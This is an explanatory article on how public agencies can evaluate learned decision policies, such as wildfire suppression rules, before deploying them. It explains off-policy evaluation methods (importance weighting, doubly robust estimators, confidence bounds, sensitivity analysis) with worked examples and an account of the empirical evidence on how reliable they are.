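# Evaluating learned decision policies for public agencies before deployment

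## What a learned policy is and why an agency often cannot try it first

A learned decision policy is a rule, worked out by computer from data or simulation, that maps what an agency observes to an action. This is the narrow computer science sense of "policy"; a public policy also includes aims, laws and budgets. Researchers have proposed learned policies for deciding when to fight a wildfire, when to restrict movement in an epidemic, and who should get a scarce test, phone call or place in a programme. Many come from reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that find a policy by improving the total reward it earns over a sequence of decisions. Before an agency relies on such a rule, it needs some estimate of how well the rule will work, but for many of these decisions it cannot get one by trying the rule on the public.

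### A lightning fire as a decision problem

When lightning starts a fire in a national forest, the manager can send crews to put it out or let it burn itself out. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) models this one choice for part of the Deschutes National Forest in eastern Oregon. The model is simple enough to introduce the field's vocabulary.

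The *state* is the condition of the forest when the manager has to choose. In the Oregon model it is a map of about a million pixels, with 13 variables for each. There are two *actions*, Suppress and Let Burn. The weather and the fuel then determine how far the fire spreads, the trees grow back, and the next lightning fire brings a new state and a new choice. A *reward function* turns the results into a number. McGregor and colleagues built theirs from firefighting costs, timber harvest, smoky days, the vegetation's distance from an official restoration target, and the kind of forest that hikers and campers prefer. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. The *horizon* is the span of decisions over which the manager judges the results, here a hundred years of fires.

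A policy for this forest has to specify a decision for every fire. The Oregon policies base that decision on whether rain or snow will probably end the fire within eight days, how much fuel has built up, how dry it is, and whether the date is close to the start or end of the fire season. Fourteen adjustable thresholds define what counts as "much", "dry" and "close", so choosing a policy means choosing values for those thresholds.

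The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it would earn if the agency followed it. For a policy with thresholds $\theta$, the definition that McGregor and colleagues use comes to

$$V_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0, and $h$ is the horizon. The sign $\sum$ adds up the rewards from all $h$ steps, each multiplied first by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that chance decides, such as where lightning strikes and which way the wind blows.

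An invented example shows how changing only $\gamma$ or $h$ can change which action scores better. Each step is a year. Suppressing today's fire causes a loss of 1 unit now, but it leaves undergrowth in place, which creates an even chance of a fire causing a loss of 12 units in thirty years. Letting today's fire burn causes a loss of 3 units now, in smoke and lost timber, and nothing later. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, suppression scores −1 − (0.74 × 6), or about −5.4, so letting the fire burn is better at −3. With $\gamma$ at 0.96, suppression scores about −2.8 and is slightly better. With a ten-year horizon, the later fire is left out of the sum, and suppression scores −1 against −3.

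Real fire managers have more options than the Oregon model includes. The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026) lists four strategies: full suppression, confining a fire within a chosen perimeter, protecting particular places while the rest burns, and monitoring. Managers can also change strategy while a fire is burning, whereas the model allows one choice per ignition.

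### Where the policy comes from

RL can work in a simulator, a program that imitates the forest or the epidemic. The computer starts with some policy, runs it through many simulated trajectories, adds up the rewards, alters the policy and tries again. In a typical case, *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) trained a simulated helicopter to drop water on simulated fires, and after 300,000 training steps it had learned to circle the flame front. The paper reports that 1,529 map cells burned under the trained policy and 4,931 under a fixed rule. But the fixed rule dropped water without observing the fire, so the gap is a poor guide to how the policy would compare with a human crew.

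The other raw material is an agency's own records of what staff observed, what they did and what happened next. The rule staff followed, whether or not anyone wrote it down, is the *behaviour policy*. The new rule is the *target policy*, and estimating its value from records made under the old one is called off-policy evaluation (OPE). Many projects use both sources. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of fire growth to 8,336 daily observations of American fires from 2015 to 2024, then used it to calculate which crews should go to which fires. The method is mathematical optimisation, not RL in the strict sense, but an agency that wanted to use it would face the same question about evidence.

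Three kinds of decision recur in this literature. The first is how to respond to a wildfire, where the state is the fire, the fuel, the weather and the available crews, and the action is to suppress the fire, wait or move a crew. The second is how to control an epidemic, where a health ministry observes infections and hospital beds and chooses each week how far to restrict contact, weighing illness against the harm from closures. The third is how to allocate something scarce, such as border tests for travellers, phone calls to patients from a few health workers, or places for applicants. Less is usually at stake in each allocation decision, but there are many more of them.

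### Why agencies cannot simply try it

Some harm cannot be undone. Lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on 4 July 2025. Two days later the park superintendent chose to confine and contain it, and reaffirmed that choice on 9 and 11 July. Between 11 and 13 July the fire destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge, employee housing and other buildings. It eventually burned about 145,500 acres, and the Department of the Interior puts the cost of suppression at $141 million. An agency that tested a policy of letting more fires burn would risk similar losses at every ignition. Fighting more fires also puts firefighters at risk. Three federal firefighters died in Colorado in June 2026 when a fast-growing fire they were attacking overran them.

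Dragon Bravo also shows how little an agency can learn from a single outcome. *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge* (Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that the park service at first defended its handling of the fire by saying that a sudden wind shift had far exceeded the forecasts. The federal review pointed instead to leadership, preparedness and coordination, and concluded that the most consequential causes were not environmental. The park service's explanation implies that a defensible decision met bad luck, while the review's findings suggest that the same strategy might have held under managers who reassessed it as conditions worsened. Either way, one fire cannot show whether confining such fires is a good policy on average, which is what a policy's value measures.

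Disasters are also rare, which makes a trial uninformative even where it is tolerable. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) reports that the four Interior agencies that supplied crews for the new US Wildland Fire Service have extinguished 98% of the fires they handle. Suppose a new policy cut the remaining 2% to 1%. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), a trial would need roughly 2,300 fires under each policy to detect the improvement. The country recorded 77,850 fires in 2025, enough for such a trial. But the fires that destroy a town or a lodge are a small fraction of the 2%, and a trial large enough to count those would run for many years.

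Other effects take decades to appear. From 1935, a federal rule required agencies to put out each new fire by 10 a.m. the following day. Michael Dudley, a retired Forest Service fire director, told Bellisle and Brown that this rule is the reason today's forests are overgrown, because crews became so good at putting out fires that fuel kept building up. The rule would probably have looked successful in a five-year trial.

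Sometimes an agency has no comparison group. In April 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum directed his department to start the season with a presumption of full suppression for every wildfire on federal land, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. This is a policy in the sense defined above, and about the simplest kind, since the presumed action is the same whatever the state. The department applied it everywhere at once, so no similar forests remain under the old approach for comparison. A government that closes schools nationwide has the same problem. Closing them in only half its regions would not give a clean comparison, because people travel and preventing infections in one region also reduces spread to its neighbours.

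Statisticians call that last problem *interference*, which means that treating one person or place changes the outcome for another. Fires interfere with each other because they share crews. In August 2026 The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) described a season in which requests for help or equipment were going unanswered. If a trial in such a season sends an extra crew to a fire under the new policy, a fire under the old policy may go without a crew it needs. The new policy then looks better than it is, partly because it has worsened results under the old one.

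Policies for allocating phone calls or programme places are easier to try first, because staff can often assign these by lottery and missing a call seldom does serious harm. For fires and epidemics, officials mostly have to rely on old records, simulators, small trials and comparable systems already in use.

### Four ways a promising policy can disappoint

A policy can pursue the wrong objective. McGregor and colleagues scored outcomes in different ways, using the same forest and simulator. When they scored outcomes as home owners might, counting only smoke and recreation, the best policy they found suppressed about 80% of fires. When they scored outcomes as timber companies might, the best policy let most fires burn. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes a test bed where eight simulated crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight fire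 on a grid. The reward at each step is the negative of the burning added in that step, so a policy trained there receives no reward for leaving a useful fire alone. More data would not help, because the problem is in how the designers defined the reward.

Records can support a wrong inference about what past actions achieved. Boussioux and colleagues point out that managers sent more crews to more dangerous fires, so a naive reading of the records may make crews look less useful than they are. Their method adjusts for dangers that appear in the data, such as weather, terrain and vegetation. It cannot adjust for dangers that managers saw but did not record, and the bias that remains is called *hidden confounding*. Boussioux and colleagues also removed observations of fires growing by more than about 4,000 acres a day, the fastest 15%, and say that their model covers ordinary active fires,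 not extreme ones. That is reasonable for routine dispatch, but it leaves the policy with almost no information about the days when fires grow fastest.

A simulator can be wrong about the world. Electric utilities sometimes cut power to lines in dry, windy weather so that the lines cannot start fires. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) compared shutoff plans under two assumptions about how the risk of ignition rises with the power a line carries. Plans based on a straight-line rise left lines in some areas running at highly dangerous levels when the risk in fact jumped at a threshold. The reinforcement learning policy, trained on the threshold version, cut the flow through those areas almost to zero. The test clearly shows the danger of a wrong assumption, but it is weaker evidence for the policy, because the "true" model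 was also an assumption and the policy had trained on it.

Errors in records and simulators do more harm when a computer searches for the best policy, because a computer that compares thousands of candidates will tend to pick one whose score is too high by luck. McGregor and colleagues encountered this problem in Oregon. Their full simulator took up to seven hours to produce a single hundred-year trajectory, so they searched with a faster approximation, called a *surrogate model*. When they ran the winning policies on the full simulator, they found that the surrogate's estimates were too high in every case, though still within the middle half of the full simulator's results.

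Conditions can change after the data are collected. The fire records that Boussioux and colleagues used end in 2024. Since then the government has merged the Interior crews into one service and ordered full suppression. In 2025 the Forest Service carried out only about half as much deliberate burning as in 2023 or 2024, according to figures Michigan Public cites. Fuel, staffing and decision habits are all becoming less like those in the records. The new order will affect future records too. If managers now suppress nearly every fire, the next decade of data will contain few fires that managers chose to let burn, so it will be of little use for judging a policy that would let some burn.

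### What agencies use now

Wildfire agencies use a good deal of AI in 2026, mostly to inform decisions rather than make them. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, listed monitoring, detection, sharing information and data transfer as uses in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026). California has run an AI system on more than 1,100 cameras since 2023, and its operators credit it with detecting over 1,200 confirmed fires that year, some before anyone called 911. The state's fire agency also uses AI to map buildings, cleared ground and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (FireRescue1, 2026). *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that federal crews use drones to map fires and find hotspots,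 while AI forecasts of fire and smoke are still being tested.

Potential Control Locations, a Forest Service model, is probably the tool that comes closest to making the suppression decision. It uses machine learning to estimate where crews have a good chance of stopping a fire. *Wildfire Management* (Howard, 2025), testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, describes its use on a Colorado fire in 2022. The model estimated better odds of stopping the fire on the western side of the operating area, and responders took that into account when planning their deployment, but they chose the strategy themselves.

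None of these accounts describes an agency that has adopted a learned suppression policy. Fallon told Falconer that fire officials remain in control of strategy and that research like the crew-assignment work of Boussioux and colleagues may help, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree." The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no "high-impact" uses, the label that federal guidance gives to AI with serious consequences for rights or safety. This is weaker evidence because the department classifies its own systems and the page is undated. All of these sources concern wildfire, so they do not show whether any health authority has followed a learned lockdown policy. Howard told Congress that fire agencies may hesitate to adopt models without more evidence that the models work, and that testing should continue, including in real operations.

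## Estimating a new policy's results from records of past decisions

An agency's records hold some evidence about policies it has never followed. Managers who usually suppress fires will have let some burn, and the results of those fires give some indication of what would happen under a more permissive policy. Off-policy evaluation methods differ in how they adjust for staff having followed a different policy, and each relies on assumptions that an agency can only partly check.

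This section uses an invented example throughout. An agency has records of 100 fires with the same recorded fuel, weather and season. Managers suppressed 90 of them and let 10 burn. The target policy would let every such fire burn. The agency scores each fire by its cost, the negative of its reward, so lower is better. Of the 10 fires left to burn, nine had a cost of 1 unit each and one had a cost of 50.

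### Weighting the records

Importance weighting counts each record according to how much likelier its action is under the target policy than it was in practice. Write $\mu(a|s)$ for the probability that managers took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that the target policy would. With $n$ records of a single decision each, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}$$

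The 90 suppressed fires get weight 0, because the target policy would never suppress them. Each let-burn fire gets weight 1/0.1, or 10, so the ten let-burn records represent all 100 fires. Nine of these fires cost 1 each and one cost 50, so the estimated cost is 10 × (9 + 50) / 100, or 5.9 per fire. If the most expensive fire had also cost 1, the estimate would be 1.0.

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in the lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove that this estimate is right on average. An action appears in the records with probability $\mu$ and its outcome is weighted by $\pi/\mu$, so the two $\mu$'s cancel. But an agency has only one set of records. If one let-burn fire in ten costs 50 and the rest cost 1, a set of ten has a 35% chance of containing no expensive fires, and the agency would then see an average cost of 1.0 when the true average is 5.9. Agarwal and Kakade also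 show that the variance of the estimate rises with the square of the weights.

A common variant, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose managers let each of 100 fires burn with probability 0.1, but by chance let 13 burn, at a cost of 1 each. The plain formula gives an average cost of 1.3, although no fire cost more than 1. The self-normalised formula gives 1.0. It has a small bias that shrinks as records accumulate, but usually has much less variance than the plain formula.

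Both versions need the probabilities $\mu$. An agency that allocates places by lottery knows them, as Greece did when an algorithm chose which travellers to test at its borders. Fire managers do not record a probability, so an analyst has to estimate it from how often they let similar fires burn, and the estimate depends on which fires the analyst counts as similar.

### Overlap and the effect of the horizon

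Weighting also requires overlap, which means that managers must sometimes have taken each action that the target policy would take in the same state. If they suppressed every fire within a mile of a town, weighting their records cannot show what would happen if such fires were left to burn. Agarwal and Kakade note that when the target policy and the managers' past policy systematically disagree on some share of cases, an error proportional to that share is generally unavoidable.

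The direction of the error depends on how the agency scores outcomes. In the plain formula, cases with no matching record add zero to the sum. If the score is a cost, those cases count as having no cost, so a policy of letting fires burn near towns looks better than it is. If the analyst rescales outcomes to run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, those cases count as the worst outcome and the policy looks worse than it is, which is the safer error.

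Overlap can hold and still be thin. A standard gauge is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. For the 100 fires it is 100² / (10 × 10²), or 10. Uneven weights lower it further. If one of the ten fires were of a kind that managers let burn only once in a hundred times, its weight would be 100 and the effective sample size would fall to about 3.

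Suppose the agency evaluates the policy over three consecutive fires in the same forest, and managers let each one burn with probability 0.1. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its decisions. A trajectory matches the target policy only if managers let all three fires burn, which happens about once in a thousand trajectories. Of 10,000 recorded trajectories, about 10 match, each with a weight of 1,000, so the effective sample size is again 10. With ten fires, the agency would need ten billion trajectories to expect a single match.

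Analysts can avoid part of this loss by weighting each fire's cost only by the decisions made up to and including that fire, since later decisions cannot affect it. That leaves about 1,000 usable trajectories for the first fire, 100 for the second and 10 for the third. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for this step-wise version and note that its variance can still easily grow exponentially with the horizon.

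### Predicting outcomes instead

The *direct method* uses the records to fit a model $\hat q(s,a)$ that predicts the result of each action in each state. It then averages the model's predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat q(s_i, \pi(s_i))$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the target policy takes in state $s_i$. For 100 identical fires this again gives 5.9, because the best prediction for a let-burn fire is the average of the ten on record. The methods part when the fires differ. Suppose all ten let-burn fires were in damp woods and the target policy would let fires in dry woods burn as well. Weighting has no records to work with there. The direct method extends the trend it found in damp woods and produces a number anyway. If cost rises gently with dryness and then jumps once flames reach the tree crowns, that number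 will be far too low. More records of damp fires will not correct it.

For a sequence of decisions, the usual direct method is *fitted Q evaluation*. It works backwards from the last decision. The analyst first fits a model of the reward from the final decision, then a model of the reward from the last two, and so on:

$$\hat Q_k(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, \hat Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s')) \,\middle|\, s, a \right], \qquad \hat Q_0 = 0$$

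Here $k$ is the number of decisions remaining and $s'$ is the state that follows. At each stage, the analyst adds each recorded step's reward to the previous model's prediction for the next state, then regresses these sums on the state and action to get the new model. The estimate is the average of $\hat Q_h$ over the starting states, with actions chosen by the target policy.

Using a model avoids multiplying weights. To model the third fire, the analyst can use all of the roughly 1,000 trajectories in which managers let the third fire burn, whatever they did with the first two. This is valid only if the recorded state includes everything about the past that affects the future. The overlap problem also remains, but it now affects the model's predictions instead of the weights. A forest has unusually little fuel after two fires have been left to burn. Only about 100 of the 10,000 trajectories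 reach that condition, and managers let the third fire burn in about 10 of those. The model's predictions for the forests that the target policy would create are therefore based mostly on data from other kinds of forest. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

### Combining weights and predictions

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For one decision,

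$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + w_i\left(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The term in round brackets is the model's error on a fire whose result is known. If the model is good, these errors are small or cancel out, so a mistake in the weights has little effect on the estimate. Correct weights make the recorded errors represent all the fires, so adding them back removes the bias even when the model is poor.

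The 100 fires illustrate this, assuming the true cost is 5.9. A model might wrongly predict a cost of 2 for every let-burn fire. An analyst might also wrongly put the probability that managers let these fires burn at 20%, and so use a weight of 5 instead of 10.

| | Correct weight (10) | Wrong weight (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts 5.9 (correct) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Model predicts 2 (wrong) | 5.9 | 3.95 |

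The two mistakes do harm only when they occur together. Here the protection against a single mistake is exact in each sample, but with real records it holds only on average or as the number of records grows.

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by applying the same correction at every step, working backwards. With $k$ decisions remaining,

$$\hat V^{(k)}_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V^{(k-1)}_{\text{DR}} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

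where $\rho_t$ is the weight for that decision alone and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the model's prediction under the target policy. When the behaviour policy's probabilities are known, the result is right on average whatever the model predicts, provided the analyst fitted the model on separate records. A good model serves to reduce the variance.

Jiang and Li prove that, if an analyst does not assume that the recorded state captures everything relevant about the past, no unbiased method can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. That estimator still has variance from chance differences in how each forest develops, multiplied by the square of the weight accumulated so far. In the fire example, the squared weight averages 10 after one decision, 100 after two and 1,000 after three.

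Later estimators accept some bias or make stronger assumptions to reduce variance. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, normalise the weights and then blend the result with a purely model-based estimate, choosing the mix that should minimise the total error. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the product of weights with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. It combines this ratio with a value model so that the estimate is accurate if either the ratio or the model is. This helps with long horizons, but it again requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant.

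### A bound in place of an estimate

An agency deciding whether to adopt a policy may care less about the best guess than about how bad the policy could plausibly be. A *high-confidence lower bound* is a number that the policy's true value exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The textbook version, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts a margin from the estimate:

$$V \ge \hat V_{\text{IW}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

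Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error and $b$ is the largest possible weighted reward. If costs are rescaled so that a cost of 50 scores 0 and no cost scores 1, the estimate is 0.88, $b$ is 10 and the margin is 1.22. The resulting bound of −0.34 is useless because it is below the worst possible score. Cutting the margin to 0.1 would take about 15,000 fires, or about 150 million trajectories in the three-fire version.

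Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a much tighter bound by trimming the largest weighted returns. They replace any weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. Trimming can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the trimmed average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If $\bar Y$ and $s_Y^2$ are the average and variance of the trimmed returns, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

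$$V \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2 s_Y^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The analyst chooses $c$ using a separate 5% of the records. Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on 100,000 trajectories from a standard problem in which a simulated car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill in at most 20 decisions. The average weighted return was 0.191, and their 95% bound was 0.154. Hoeffding's bound was −5,831,000 because it depends on the largest weighted return theoretically possible, which was about 2.5 billion, although the largest observed was 316.

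The guarantee assumes that the trajectories are independent, that the behaviour probabilities are known, and that returns cannot fall below zero on the chosen scale. Fires that compete for the same crews violate the independence assumption. Using the bound to judge future decisions also requires conditions to stay the same, which is a strong assumption for forests whose fuel and management are both changing. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh stress this requirement in a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015).

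The second paper also covers choosing among candidates. If an agency tests two policies on the same records, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can reach 10%, and it rises with each additional candidate. The paper's method therefore uses a fifth of the records to pick one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the agency keeps its current policy. The paper also offers two approximate bounds, one from a t-test and one from repeatedly resampling the records (the bootstrap). These need less data, but their error rate can exceed the stated one. On artificial data with a long tail like that of weighted returns, the exact bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size, although a 5% error rate was allowed. An agency that uses only the exact bound will therefore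 reject some good policies because it has too few records.

For single decisions, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues built a lower bound around the self-normalised estimate in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020). When overlap is poor, Steier advises analysts in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to report intervals and delay deployment until they can collect more data.

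### What the fire chief saw

All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the fire chief let only ten of the 100 fires burn, because they were heading into a wet meadow, which the database doesn't record. Each of the ten cost 1, so the estimated average cost of letting every fire burn is 1.0. If each of the other 90 would have cost 20 if left to burn, the true average is 18.1.

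This is hidden confounding. More records from the same chief would make the agency more confident in the estimate without correcting it. Double robustness does not help either, because the model and the weights are both estimated from records that leave out the meadow.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how far the estimate could move if such a factor existed. One common version supposes that the hidden factor could multiply or divide the odds of a fire being left to burn by at most $\Lambda$. If the recorded probability is $p$, the correct weight for a let-burn fire lies between

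$$1 + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \Lambda\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

With $p$ at 0.1 and $\Lambda$ at 2, each fire's weight is between 5.5 and 19 instead of exactly 10. In the original example of ten fires, nine cost 1 and one cost 50. The analyst finds the weights in this range that give the highest and lowest estimates, keeping their total at 100 because the ten fires still have to represent all hundred. The single estimate of 5.9 becomes a range from 3.7 to 10.3. With $\Lambda$ at 3, the range is 3.0 to 14.7. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to both ranges.

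The most useful result is often the value of $\Lambda$ at which the decision would change. If suppression costs 8 per fire, letting these fires burn looks cheaper until $\Lambda$ reaches about 1.5. Officials can compare that value with the effects of factors they record. If wind alone changes the chief's odds threefold, an unrecorded factor could plausibly change them 1.5-fold, and the case for the new policy is weak.

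Reweighting cannot account for a loss that no recorded fire suffered, so if all ten fires had a loss of 1, the range would run from 1.0 to 1.0 whatever the value of $\Lambda$. A finite $\Lambda$ also assumes that the chief let some fires of every kind burn, which is false in the wet meadow case. The uncertainty compounds over several decisions. With $\Lambda$ at 2, the weight for three let-burn fires in a row could be anything from about 166 to about 6,900.

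### Adding synthetic records

When few real trajectories match the target policy, analysts can fit a generative model to the records and use it to produce more. But if the model is biased, a thousand synthetic trajectories give a narrow interval around a wrong value. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to use synthetic data without this false precision.

Their DR-PPI method estimates a policy's average value across all starting states. The analyst splits the real records in half and fits a generative model to one half. The average return of the model's synthetic trajectories is the first estimate. Each real trajectory in the other half then gives a correction, equal to its weighted return minus the average return of synthetic trajectories from the same starting state. The analyst swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results. The method has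 the structure of the doubly robust estimator, with a generative model as the predictor. Their other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one starting state, such as a particular forest in its present condition. It measures how far real and synthetic returns from similar starts differ, reweights those differences towards the target policy, and uses them to widen the synthetic estimate into an interval.

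Mandyam and colleagues tested DR-PPI and CP-Gen on an inventory simulator, a simulator of sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot and hospital records of potassium treatment. Simply pooling synthetic and real trajectories in a weighted estimate failed on all four. On the hospital records, it gave an interval less than 0.01 wide that missed the true value of 0.746. DR-PPI's interval contained the true value but was 1.19 wide. Over repeated runs, DR-PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, and CP-Gen's did so 92% to 98% of the time.

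The synthetic data added little precision. DR-PPI's interval was about 3% narrower than the best one from real records alone in the sepsis simulator, and less than 1% narrower in the inventory problem. In the other two tests, ordinary weighting with the bootstrap did slightly better. This is unsurprising because the correction still depends on weighted real trajectories, so it has the same overlap problem. DR-PPI's guarantee also holds only as the number of records grows, and it doesn't account for the effect of capping very large weights, which Mandyam and colleagues sometimes found necessary. In the three-fire example, a cap of 100 would reduce a plain weighted estimate to a tenth of what it should be.

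### Training policies that are easier to evaluate

An agency can also change the target policy instead of the estimator. If the policy let a random 20% of the 100 fires burn instead of all of them, let-burn fires would have a weight of 2 and suppressed fires a weight of 0.89, and the effective sample size would rise from 10 to 90. For 10,000 trajectories of three fires each, it would rise from 10 to about 7,300. But if letting these fires burn is better, the cautious policy gains only a ninth as much per fire as letting them all burn.

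Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, build this trade-off into training. Their objective rewards a policy for its value and penalises it for being hard to predict:

$$\max_\pi \; V_\pi - \beta E_\pi$$

where $E_\pi$ is the average squared gap between the policy's true and estimated values, and $\beta$ sets how much that gap matters. They prove that when the method of estimation is fixed, raising $\beta$ can never increase the policy's value. Let policy 1 be the best choice at $\beta_1$ and policy 2 the best at a larger $\beta_2$. Each does at least as well as the other on its own objective:

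$$V_1 - \beta_1 E_1 \ge V_2 - \beta_1 E_2, \qquad V_2 - \beta_2 E_2 \ge V_1 - \beta_2 E_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(E_1-E_2) \ge 0$, so policy 2's error is no larger than policy 1's. The first inequality then gives $V_1 - V_2 \ge \beta_1(E_1 - E_2) \ge 0$, so policy 2's value is no larger either. In three simple video games, returns fell as $\beta$ rose.

Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers trained the evaluator together with the policy. Their evaluator is a neural network that uses the policy's results in a few short test scenarios to predict the policy's value elsewhere. In three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies achieved between 99.9% and 105% of the return from standard training. The evaluator had smaller errors than fitted Q evaluation and step-wise weighting in all three tasks, and smaller errors than the doubly robust method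 in two.

A major limitation for agencies is that the evaluator learned by comparing its predictions with the policy's actual results in the environment where it would be used. In the video games, each round of training used 6,400 steps in that environment and only 50 in the test scenarios. An agency can't do that with real fires, so it would have to train both parts in a simulator, and the evaluator's accuracy would then depend on the simulator's.

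### Showing that a better policy exists

Sometimes the records contain too little data to support any particular policy but enough to show that some policy would do better than treating every case alike. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, rank three tasks by how much data they need. Finding the best policy takes at least as much data as finding one that improves on treating every case alike, which in turn takes at least as much as showing that such a policy exists without identifying it. The framework covers single decisions with two possible actions and a fixed number of case types.

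It can be easier to show that some types of case would benefit from a different decision than to identify those types, because an analyst can pool weak evidence across types. For example, an agency might have records for a million types of fire, with one fire suppressed and one left to burn for each type. If letting fires burn helped no type, chance would still make it look better in up to about 500,000 of the comparisons, give or take about 500. If it looked better in 505,000, the excess would be ten times the expected variation, so some types must benefit and suppressing every fire cannot be the best rule. The count does not show which types benefit. Bastani and colleagues add up squared effects instead of counting, and they also require evidence that suppression is better for some types, which rules out letting every fire burn as the best rule.

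They construct cases in which this test needs only one record per type and action, while a large class of "monotone" methods for finding an improving policy needs more records per type and action as the number of types grows. Monotone methods never treat one type while leaving out another with stronger evidence of benefit. The required number grows slowly, at less than the sixteenth root of the number of types, and the proof does not rule out better methods of other kinds. It also assumes normally distributed outcomes with known variances, and enough recorded information to rule out hidden confounding.

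Bastani and colleagues suggest using the result to decide whether to collect more records, measure more about each case, run a randomised trial or give up on a data-driven rule. A positive result would not justify changing how fires are fought, because it does not identify a policy to adopt.

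## How reliable estimates from past records have proved

Researchers can measure the error of an off-policy estimate only when they know the target policy's true value. In a simulator, they can find that value by running the policy many times, then compare it with each estimator's result from records made under a different policy. Two large tests of this kind appeared in 2019 and 2021. With real records, nobody knows the true value, so the evidence comes mostly from examining particular studies closely. The best-documented case is a policy for treating sepsis in intensive care.

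### Tests against known values

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 estimators on eight simulated problems, which ranged from two decisions per trajectory to 1,000 in a racing video game. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its value and repeated every experiment ten times. Their main error measure was the average squared error divided by the square of the true value, so a score of 0.01 means estimates are typically about 10% off. They also counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one.

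No estimator won consistently. The table shows how four of the stronger ones did.

| Estimator | Share of conditions in which it was near the best | Conditions that suited it |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of weighting and fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | The model leaves out information that matters |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Chance plays a large part, and the new policy differs greatly from the old |
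| Ratio of state visits | 19.0% | Long horizon, similar policies |
| Step-wise self-normalised weighting | 4.7% | Short horizon, similar policies |

Fitted Q evaluation did best when records were scarce. Methods that combine a model with weights matched or overtook it as records accumulated, but they often did worse when analysts had to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities from limited data, as most agencies would have to.

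Voloshin and colleagues also found that a larger difference between policies can reduce accuracy more than a longer horizon, which is commonly thought to be the main source of error. They started with a short problem and two similar policies, then either lengthened the horizon or moved the target policy further from the old one, by amounts that count as equal under a standard measure of mismatch. The estimates became ten times less accurate with the longer horizon and a hundred times less accurate with the more different policy. In the racing game, no model-based or fitted-value method clearly beat the assumption that the new policy would do exactly as well as the old one.

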